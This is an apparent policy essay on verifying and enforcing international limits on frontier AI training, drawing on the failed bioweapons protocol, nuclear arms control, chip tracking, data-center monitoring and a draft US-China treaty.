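The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no system for checking compliance. A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. After Iraq's and the Soviet Union's secret programs came to light, the members agreed in 1994 to negotiate a protocol, an additional treaty to strengthen the convention. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a 218-page compromise text. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits to randomly chosen ones, answer questions about their declarations and, in rare cases, submit to an investigation.

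On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the meeting in Geneva that the United States would not support the text, even with changes. The State Department's Office of International Information Programs published his full statement as *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). His main argument was that inspections do not work for biology. Only a limited number of factories make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and their equipment is recognizable, but almost any sizable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. The protocol would have covered a small selection of such sites, and inspectors would have visited only a sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat.

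Mahley also said the visits would endanger secrets. The United States had the largest declared biological defense program, and describing it fully would expose sensitive information. But if the rules exempted some of this work, a country that was cheating could use the same exemptions to hide its violations. Companies also had secrets to protect. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of a product's market, and the arrangement of its equipment can reveal how the company keeps its costs down. A company that used its right to conceal things during a visit might be falsely accused of cheating. Mahley added that parts of the text would make it hard to win the Senate's approval, and he objected to other countries' demands to end existing export controls on biological equipment.

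Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, reply that Mahley should have compared the protocol with the convention alone, which provides for no visits, rather than with a perfect system. The protocol would not have required declarations from every site that could conceivably make weapons. Surveys by other governments suggested 30 to 50 declared facilities in Canada, about 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries combined. Nothing in the text required a government to reveal weaknesses in its defenses. The exemptions that Mahley criticized existed partly because the United States had asked for them, and it had itself proposed short-notice on-site measures in 1994. Similar warnings about harm to innocent companies had preceded the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Pearson and colleagues say that inspections under that convention proved those warnings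 wrong.

Some of their figures support both sides. They estimate that inspectors would visit 3.6 percent of declared facilities a year, or 90 of an assumed 2,500 worldwide, so an average facility could expect a visit about every 28 years. Visits that rare would put few secrets at risk, but they would also catch few cheats. Pearson and colleagues answer that the visits were meant to build confidence in the declarations, not to catch anyone out, and that a government planning a secret program could never be sure of escaping notice. The two sides therefore disagreed largely about how much checking would be worthwhile. At the congressional hearing where Mahley (2001) presented *The Biological Weapons Convention*, James Leonard, a former American ambassador, accepted that the protocol had clear flaws but argued that completing it would still make the United States safer.

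Mahley also said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. Coe and Vaynman's theory does not allow for this, because it assumes that enough access will always expose cheating and that the only question is what else it exposes. Pearson and colleagues call Mahley's claim misleading, since inspections elsewhere have settled some suspicions and strengthened others. If Mahley was right about biology, a better way of protecting secrets would not have saved the protocol.

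The protocol might have failed even with American support. Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, reported from Geneva the same day that some fifty countries, nearly all those taking part, had backed the chairman's text as the basis for concluding the talks. But Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks were heading for deadlock. Russia, which many suspected of continuing the Soviet program, wanted to define permitted quantities of germs and toxins, which would have put smaller stocks beyond challenge. It had also proposed that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, could order an investigation. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to dismantle export controls. Because the talks ran by consensus, any of these governments could have blocked an agreement.

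Delegations could support a text as a basis for agreement without accepting it, and Mahley quoted some that were still making demands of this kind that same week. Ward's prediction is therefore plausible, though the American refusal meant that nobody had to reveal how far they would have compromised. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks collapsed that summer.

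The case is a warning for AI because the United States refused transparency when it had the most to reveal. It had the most extensive declared biodefense program and a large biotechnology industry, and it now has many of the leading AI companies. Frontier AI is easier to inspect in one respect, because it involves far fewer sites. That advantage would shrink if better algorithms made it possible to train a dangerous model in an ordinary server room.

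### What companies and governments disclose now

The broadest international reporting system for AI developers grew out of the G7, a group of seven large democracies. In October 2023, the G7 published a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization made up mostly of wealthy democracies, opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire on seven subjects, including how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

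Twenty organizations had reported by September 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several large Japanese companies, but no leading Chinese developer. The framework asks for annual updates, so a second set of reports was due in 2026. Participation is voluntary, the OECD does not audit the answers, and companies face no penalty for replying vaguely or not at all. The questions are mainly about policies and procedures, which belong near the top of the table of sensitive information. Companies do not have to disclose how many chips they have or list their training runs, and governments do not report on their own military or intelligence work.

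Government AI safety institutes go somewhat further, because their staff test models themselves. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, the two formed an international network with institutes and other public bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. Members compare methods and sometimes run the same tests on the same model. Their first joint exercise used a version of Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download, so the exercise put no secrets at risk.

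In late 2024 the British and American institutes also tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release and published some of the results. This was a limited outside check, because the companies chose to give access, the two governments are close allies, and the testers were examining a product rather than a government's compliance with a promise. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That December the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a member, and its AI incident channel with Washington is separate from the network.

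The American center has tested Chinese models anyway. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, whose weights it could download without Beijing's permission. Such tests need no inspectors, but they cover only models that a company has decided to release. They cannot show what a developer is keeping private or how it is using its chips, and a rival government would need to know both before accepting a limit on training.

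## Verification: checking compliance without trust

To check whether a rival is complying with a limit, a government needs evidence from chips, buildings, power lines and people that the rival controls. Baker and colleagues identify more than 20 ways to gather this evidence, but many have not yet been built or tested against a government determined to cheat.

### From a promise to a checkable claim

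Inspectors need narrow claims to check. A promise to develop AI responsibly is too broad to check, because no single piece of evidence would show that a government had broken it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives two examples of narrower claims: that the model running on certain computers is one that has passed certain tests, and that a training run is using the code and data the parties agreed on.

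The ban described earlier on untested training runs above 10^26 operations is also narrow enough to check. Baker and colleagues split the task into four questions.

| Question | How a government could cheat |
|---|---|
| Did the declared work happen as described? | Report fewer operations than the run used |
| Does the declared model have the required properties? | Submit a weaker model for the safety tests |
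| What did the known data centers do with the rest of their time? | Run a secret job on declared chips |
| Does anyone have chips that nobody has declared? | Train in a hidden building, or in many small ones |

A government that wanted to cheat would choose the violation its rivals were least able to detect. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of secret jobs in known data centers but only 30 percent of hidden data centers, it would build a hidden data center. Using several methods to look for the same violation makes detection more likely. Three methods that each catch half of all violations would together catch about 88 percent, provided that evading one does not make it easier to evade the others.

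Tracking how known chips spend their time is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a data center has 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 90 days it supplies 108 million chip-hours. The owner declares a run of 0.9 × 10^26 operations, which takes 62.5 million chip-hours. The developer could use the remaining 45.5 million to continue training the same model to almost 1.6 × 10^26 operations. To rule out a breach of a 10^26 limit, inspectors would need to account for all but about 6 percent of the center's chip time.

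They would also need to know how close the chips ran to their top speed. If the developer reports 40 percent of top speed but actually gets 45 percent, the declared chip-hours alone are enough to exceed the ceiling. Baker and colleagues list estimating this percentage among the problems researchers still have to solve.

Governments already require some developers to document what their systems can do, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and European authors, describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections and whistleblowers roughly belong to oversight, cryptographic records to proof, and monitoring equipment to infrastructure.

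### Counting and locating chips

AI chips are easier to trace than software because so few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms produce the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these factories could record each new chip and follow it to the data center that installs it.

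*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a registry in which owners declare how many chips they have and where, and report every sale. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and check a random sample. Cameras and jointly monitored exits would stop anyone from moving chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a registry in less than a year and start inspections immediately if they agreed to grant access.

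Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to their owners. They expect further work to account for much of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. A run of 10^26 operations lasting 90 days needs about 32,000 chips, or 3 percent of the untraced ones.

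A chip could also help prove where it is. Servers in known places send it a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so another computer cannot answer in its place. If someone extracts the key, though, another computer can answer while the chip is elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable government, and estimate that a secure system is two to four years away.

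### Looking for hidden data centers

A large data center is hard to disguise because its chips turn nearly all the electricity they consume into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what outsiders could notice about data centers of different sizes, measured by the number of H100s, Nvidia chips with about the same training speed as the H200.

| Chips | Power | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on a building that size |
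| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatt | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container |

In one open study, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. The number of sites to check also grows quickly as the size threshold falls. According to one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

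Electricity records can help identify AI data centers because AI chips draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less after closing. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw power steadily, and a foreign government would need the local utility's records to check. Aircraft can photograph a building more closely than satellites can, but only if the country allows them into its airspace or doesn't detect them.

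All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government might be able to hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one near the upper end would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could use similar reactors to power a large secret site off the grid. They therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings.

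### How fast the target is shrinking

The 32,000 chips needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would draw at least 32 megawatts, well above the minimum that satellites can find. A cheat willing to wait could use fewer chips, and with 10,000 the same run would take 289 days.

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the reduction at about six times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a figure of about three for models with public weights, with a wide margin of error. These rates imply very different numbers of chips for a 90-day run that reaches the same capability.

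| Efficiency gain per year | Now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Threefold | 32,000 | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Sixfold | 32,000 | 5,400 | 900 | 150 |

The run needs fewer than 10,000 chips after about eight months at the sixfold rate, or about 20 months at the twofold rate. Each year's new chips also do about 1.6 times as much work with the same electricity as the previous year's, according to the estimate Scher and Thiergart use, so the power needed falls faster than the table suggests.

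The decline may be slower for someone working in secret with few chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an analysis of progress from 2012 to 2023 in which most of the gains depended on scale, and only a factor of about 2.6 did not.

Anthropic has reported that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that this figure includes the later stages of training and calls it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply to the post points out that the remaining models could have used more. Even so, a rule requiring tests only above 10^26 operations would have missed most of that year's releases from one of the leading companies.

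Governments could lower the limit on training compute, but they would then have to monitor many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A 90-day run needs only about 320 chips to reach 10^24. The strictest proposal would also monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

Another option is to measure the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers train it further by reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that this doesn't capture what models learn in the later stage, when they learn to solve scientific problems and write code. An inspector would also need access to the model to measure its loss, and a government could choose not to declare its best model.

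How much this matters depends on the purpose of an agreement. If governments worry mainly about the most capable models at any given time, and those models continue to need huge data centers, satellites will remain useful. If governments want to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach indefinitely, they will eventually have to control much smaller groups of chips.

### Checking the work of a known data center

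An inspector in a server hall can count the machines but cannot see what they are computing. One way to find out is to rerun part of the computation.

During training, a developer can save a copy of the model at regular intervals and record the code and data used in between. For each record, the developer gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the file. The string does not reveal the file's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes the file. Inspectors later pick some intervals at random and repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of each one. If the result differs from the next saved copy by more than the tiny differences expected between machines, something in the record is false.

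If 1 percent of the intervals in a training run are false, re-running 300 chosen at random will expose at least one about 95 percent of the time. For a run of 10^26 operations divided into 10,000 intervals, this repeats 3 percent of the work, which would take 1,000 chips 87 days. Dividing the run into 100,000 intervals cuts that to about nine days, but the developer must then keep 100,000 copies of the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, those copies fill 200,000 terabytes.

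The developer will not want to hand its records to a rival. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data center that the parties build and guard together. The inspected side delivers its records in encrypted form, the center reruns selected computations, and the other side learns only whether the results match. An article in Lawfare describes the general principle, in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and proves to the other that the answer is correct without showing the data. Scher and Thiergart call such a mutually trusted facility "a tall order."

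Re-running the declared work shows that it is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so inspectors could attach devices called network taps to the cables and record what passes through. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes taps that only collect evidence and commit to it. Computers with no outside connection then examine random samples. The records can show which hardware did each piece of work and when.

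*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures traffic in and out of an AI cluster without either side having to trust a processor made by the other. The design is still schematic, and it does not cover hidden chips, since the gateway can only capture traffic at sites where inspectors have installed it.

Scher and Thiergart favor a simpler restriction for data centers that claim only to run finished models. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of 128, for example, and allow very little data to pass between groups. A chatbot's written answer takes up only a few kilobytes, so it could still get through, but training a trillion-parameter model across several groups could mean repeatedly exchanging terabytes of updates. Inspectors would not need to see the code, but the check will weaken if researchers find ways to train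 with much less communication.

Power meters and similar sensors are easier to explain to a suspicious host, because they measure how hard the chips are working without recording the data being processed. But they are less precise. In the 50,000-chip example, an error of more than about 6 percent would be enough to hide a breach. A developer might also disguise one kind of work as another, for instance by making training draw power in the pattern inspectors expect from a chatbot.

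### Chips that report on themselves or refuse to run

Some Nvidia chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets a program run without exposing its data to the machine's owner. The chip can also produce a signed statement of which program it ran. Harack and colleagues see this as one of two ways to produce reliable commitments about what a data center is doing; the other relies on network hardware. Baker and colleagues expect features inside chips to become the most precise source of evidence, but warn that these features pose unsolved technical problems and that owners might have to replace insecure chips.

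Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, add a secure processor beside the AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. If someone tries to break in, the enclosure disables the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate the full design would take two to five years, but think engineers could develop and test one simpler version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

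A device like this can enforce a rule as well as check it, so a cheater would have to defeat the hardware and not just escape notice. The owner might, for example, need a license for a fixed number of operations. When these ran out, the chip would stop until a regulator signed a new license, which could arrive on a portable drive if the data center had no internet connection. The chip could also block any training run above an agreed size.

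In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), Aarne and Petrie (2025) distinguish agreements that use this hardware only for verification from agreements that build rules into the chips. Built-in rules give governments more assurance, but they also make mistakes more dangerous. A bad rule or a hidden flaw could shut down computers that a country's hospitals, banks and armed forces depend on.

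### Why both sides must trust the device

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chips. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to control a device or extract information from it. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any. Beijing was also encouraging Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so security may not have been its only motive.

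The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips to help the US government catch smugglers. A treaty between rivals could use the same technology to reassure both countries. But under the bill, one government would require a tracking feature in hardware that its rival would depend on, and the rival could not be sure that the feature would do nothing else.

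The inspected government may fear that a monitoring device will be used to steal its secrets or switch off its chips, while the inspecting government may fear that the other side has rigged the device to always report compliance. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

Aarne and Petrie consider three ways for rival governments to get security hardware they can both trust. They could review an existing design together, though commercial designs rarely have to withstand an attack by a state. They could create a new design jointly and make each engineer justify every choice. Or each bloc could make its own secure processor, and every device would contain one from each. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. A country would need to trust only its own processor, although both sides would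 still have to trust the enclosure around the pair. Using two processors might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 percent of the AI chip's price to 10 percent.

Even a sound design can be altered during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing 1 in 1,000 finished devices in detail, including by imaging their internal structure. If a factory slipped in 1,000 altered devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance is under 10 percent, and with one it is 0.1 percent. Sampling therefore works well against a government that needs thousands of altered chips for a secret training run, but it offers almost no protection against one that wants to smuggle out a model, which may take only one altered device.

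Harack and colleagues prefer monitoring equipment outside the AI chip, partly for this reason. Such equipment does not have to be especially fast, so the two sides could make it together in older, less secretive factories, or test it without taking it apart.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

People can reveal a violation without any new hardware. An agreement could give employees a confidential way to report violations to inspectors, protect them from punishment and perhaps pay them. Inspectors could also interview engineers separately and compare their accounts. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the closest to ready, but say nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal they are.

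The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 200 people know and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 87 percent. With 20 people, it is about 18 percent. A government could lower both figures by choosing staff for their loyalty or threatening their families. Smaller training runs and AI systems that do more of the research would also reduce the number of people who need to know.

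Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and follow payments for chips without anyone's permission. But their findings are awkward to use in public, because a government may have to reveal how it found a hidden data center to convince anyone else, and could lose its source by doing so.

### What is ready and what is not

The main reports agree that people and physical inspections could provide some assurance soon, while the most precise and least intrusive technology needs years of work.

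| Method | What the inspected country must accept | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing | Available now, but unreliable below about 10 megawatts (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Protection for staff and access to them | Little preparation needed; effectiveness unclear (Baker and colleagues) |
| Chip registry | Declarations and spot checks | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
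| Inspectors and monitored exits | Foreigners in its data centers | Visits possible at once, monitored exits within two years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Equipment on its networks or power supply | Perhaps as little as several months for some devices (Harack and colleagues); one to three years for sensors (Scher and Thiergart) |
| FlexHEGs | A secure device attached to its AI chips | Two to five years (Scher and Thiergart) |
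| New security features inside chips | New chips in place of old ones | Several years, with no obvious way to prove they are safe (Harack and colleagues) |

Harack and colleagues' estimate of several months covers only how quickly engineers might build and install a device with a narrow purpose. They say many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of using network equipment to monitor whole data centers. Baker and colleagues expect that governments will be able to evade both on-chip and off-chip monitoring until researchers make substantial progress.

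Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify agreements to regulate the work of data centers today, but could after five years of serious effort. They rate agreements to pool AI resources for a common goal as verifiable now. They expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons even after five years, because the weapons move around and armies will not let rivals examine them.

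Those judgments allow for rapid progress in algorithms and for training spread over many small sites, but they depend on governments being able to find the relevant chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this step to fail first. If inspectors reach nearly all new chips at the factory, the danger from old ones should fade as they wear out and become outdated. A treaty that started tracking chips late would leave a larger stock hidden for longer.

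There is little sign that the five years of serious effort have begun. In their November 2026 paper, Shih and colleagues still say the mechanisms vary in maturity and call for more research and testing, involving public authorities and industry.

### How much checking is enough

No combination of methods will catch every violation, so governments have to decide how much risk to accept. Negotiations for a nuclear test ban, which began in 1958, stalled largely over this decision. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union regarded the visits as a chance to spy.

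In 1960 American negotiators asked for about 20 inspections a year. By early 1963 they had come down to seven, while Khrushchev was offering three. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, stresses that the numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept and did not come from seismologists.

Suppose a country had 70 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose among them at random. Three visits would find at least one test about 20 percent of the time, and seven would about 42 percent of the time. Better intelligence about where to look would raise both figures. The calculation gives the odds of exposure, but it doesn't show whether a 20 percent chance would deter Moscow or a 42 percent chance would satisfy the US Senate. The treaty the two governments signed in August 1963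 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

American opponents of a full ban on nuclear tests had a real technical argument. Setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity muffles the shock, so a secret test might go undetected. According to Daley, opponents emphasized the assumptions under which this would be easy, while supporters emphasized how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep the project secret. He expects similar arguments over AI. Someone who dislikes a limit on training can always describe a smaller hidden data center or a cleverer way to spread a training run across several sites.

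Better technology might not solve the verification problem. Inspectors who use AI to analyze the data they collect may catch more violations, but they may also work out a laboratory's research schedule. The inspected government then restricts what it provides, which creates new uncertainty, and the other side asks for more access. Daley wants a system that lets both governments check what inspectors collected and kept, though he admits that nobody knows whether this is possible against a capable state. He also argues for monitoring during training, so that any warning comes in time.

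The 1987 INF Treaty is the best evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors visited to check the figures and watched crews destroy the missiles, 2,692 in total by 1991. Each country could also inspect listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first, and the host had to take inspectors to the site within nine hours of their naming it. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Magna, Utah. The inspections continued until 2001.

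Moscow had once refused seven inspections a year. By 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted arms reductions and was opening up the country, so his decision reflected a change in policy as much as a better method. The treaty also required less of inspectors than a limit on AI training might. They mainly visited sites the other side had listed, and each government relied on its own satellites and spies to look for missiles elsewhere.

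*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on AI chips need not be harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation would include developing methods that protect secrets and building a partial system that governments could expand quickly once they had the political will. The INF Treaty is a useful model for declared data centers. For undeclared ones, an AI treaty would have to rely much more on tracking chips, because satellites can spot a mobile missile and its launcher but not a few hundred processors in an ordinary building.

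## Enforcement: what happens to a government that cheats

Inspectors can report that a government has broken an AI agreement, but they cannot make it stop. There is no higher authority to turn to, so the other parties would have to penalize cheating themselves.

### Punishment without a world government

The simplest response to a breach is to stop complying too. This threat works if the government that cheated wants the agreement to survive, but it is poorly suited to AI agreements. If governments signed because they feared untested models, the injured side would be retaliating with a dangerous training run of its own.

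A government that cheats may also lose its reputation, so that others hesitate to sign agreements with it on trade or nuclear weapons. But if it is a great power, they often need its signature anyway. Sanctions and trade restrictions hurt the cheat more, but they usually also hurt the government that imposes them. Military force is a more severe response. In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iranian nuclear sites, but neither has tried anything similar against a country with a large nuclear arsenal.

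*The Closing Window* (2026) acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to go that far, but suggests that those worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to punish others. This is plausible for the leaders who sign an agreement, but less so for their successors. It is also less plausible for small breaches, because few presidents would risk a war over a training run that was 20 percent over the limit.

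### How large the penalty must be

Count keeping an agreement as zero. A government that breaks it gains G if nobody notices and loses L if somebody does, and d is the chance of detection. The government does at least as well by keeping its word when:

d × L ≥ (1 − d) × G

If G is 9 and L is 3, d must be at least 75 percent. Doubling the penalty, L, to 6 lowers that minimum to 60 percent. But if punishment follows only half the time, the expected penalty falls back to 3 and the minimum returns to 75 percent.

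| Gain if not caught | Loss if punished | Chance that punishment follows detection | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| 9 | 6 | 100% | 60% |
| 9 | 6 | 50% | 75% |
| 90 | 6 | 100% | 94% |
| 90 | 30 | 100% | 75% |

Doubts about whether anyone will punish a breach can therefore cancel out the deterrent effect of better monitoring. The formula also assumes that detection comes early enough to deny a cheating government its gain. If the government keeps the gain even when caught, deterrence requires d × L ≥ G. With a gain of 9 and a penalty of 6, even certain detection would not deter it.

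### Why enforceable deals are harder to negotiate

Strong enforcement can make an agreement harder to reach. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) models cooperation in two phases. States first bargain over the terms, then keep or break the deal in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fearon agrees with earlier theorists that states have less reason to cheat when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, but points out that this expectation also gives them more reason to hold out for better terms during bargaining.

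Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would get 6 units a year from one version of a deal, 4 from another and nothing without a deal. If it holds out for the better version, it loses the 4 units it could have had for each year it waits, but winning those terms gains it an extra 2 for every year the deal lasts. If the deal will last two years, holding out leaves the government better off only if its rival gives way within a year. If the deal will last 20 years, holding out can leave it better off even if the rival takes almost ten years to give way.

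Fearon suggests that this helps explain costly standoffs in trade and arms control talks. Deadlock is therefore not always a sign of distrust, because governments that expect a training limit to hold will fight harder over the number. A short agreement with a renewal date would lower the stakes but weaken the later threat of ending cooperation. A government that doubts it can comply, perhaps because it cannot supervise every company, has a separate reason to avoid real penalties.

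The record of existing treaties looks more encouraging, since governments generally keep them even when nobody enforces them. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs) describes the managerial school of scholars, who conclude from this record that formal penalties are almost irrelevant. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but reject this conclusion. They argue that states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, and that such treaties need no penalties.

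Every government would comply with a ban on training runs above 10^30 operations today, because all 20.2 million of the world's frontier AI chips would need almost four years to reach that limit at the speeds assumed earlier. We could not infer from this compliance whether governments would obey a limit of 10^25. Similarly, we can infer little about how governments would treat a ban on autonomous weapons from their good behavior under the eleven guiding principles on those weapons.

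### Breakout

Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement and gaining a decisive lead before others can respond. A government could attempt this without a hidden data center, by expelling the inspectors and using the chips it had declared. If it could link a million chips efficiently, they would perform 10^26 operations in about three days. Sanctions usually take months or years to do serious damage.

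How much a government would gain by cheating is disputed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that once AI systems can do AI research without humans, a small lead could quickly become an enormous one. The leading state might then develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps including weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. If so, the gain from cheating, G, is so large that ordinary penalties would do little to deter it.

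Nuclear weapons are part of the case against this. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that a country can keep its nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable its whole arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. The lagging state might also catch up by stealing the leader's models, if it had enough chips to make good use of them. Delaney still estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. This expectation matters more for deterrence than whether it is correct.

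Governments might be able to reduce the incentive to cheat. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. If a country could withstand a rival's temporary lead, the rival would gain less by cheating. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive advantage to trample its adversaries. It concludes that this would be very hard if the adversaries were sure of both the advantage and the intention to use it, but that a promise might reassure adversaries who were less certain. The promise would matter most once the United States had such an advantage, when nobody could any longer punish it for breaking its word.

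### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, with a few exceptions for uses such as medicine. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times that many operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored building.

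The limits are low partly because algorithms keep improving. Koopmanschap and Barten define the "enforcement breaking point" as the point at which a policy stops working because too many people have the means to violate it. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in under three weeks, outside any monitored site. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and have inspectors interview researchers to check that they comply.

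A technical body would collect declarations and monitor training. Above it would sit an executive council, initially consisting only of the United States and China. The draft sets out a series of responses to a suspected breach:

1. The accused government acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
2. The council can order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours.
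3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, a party may sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment. It must publicly explain the attack and stop when the danger has passed, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but a small training run could finish before they pass. 10,000 chips could perform about twice the permitted number of operations in the six days allowed for an explanation and then access. A government could ask for an inspection without waiting for the explanation, but the council would still have to approve it.

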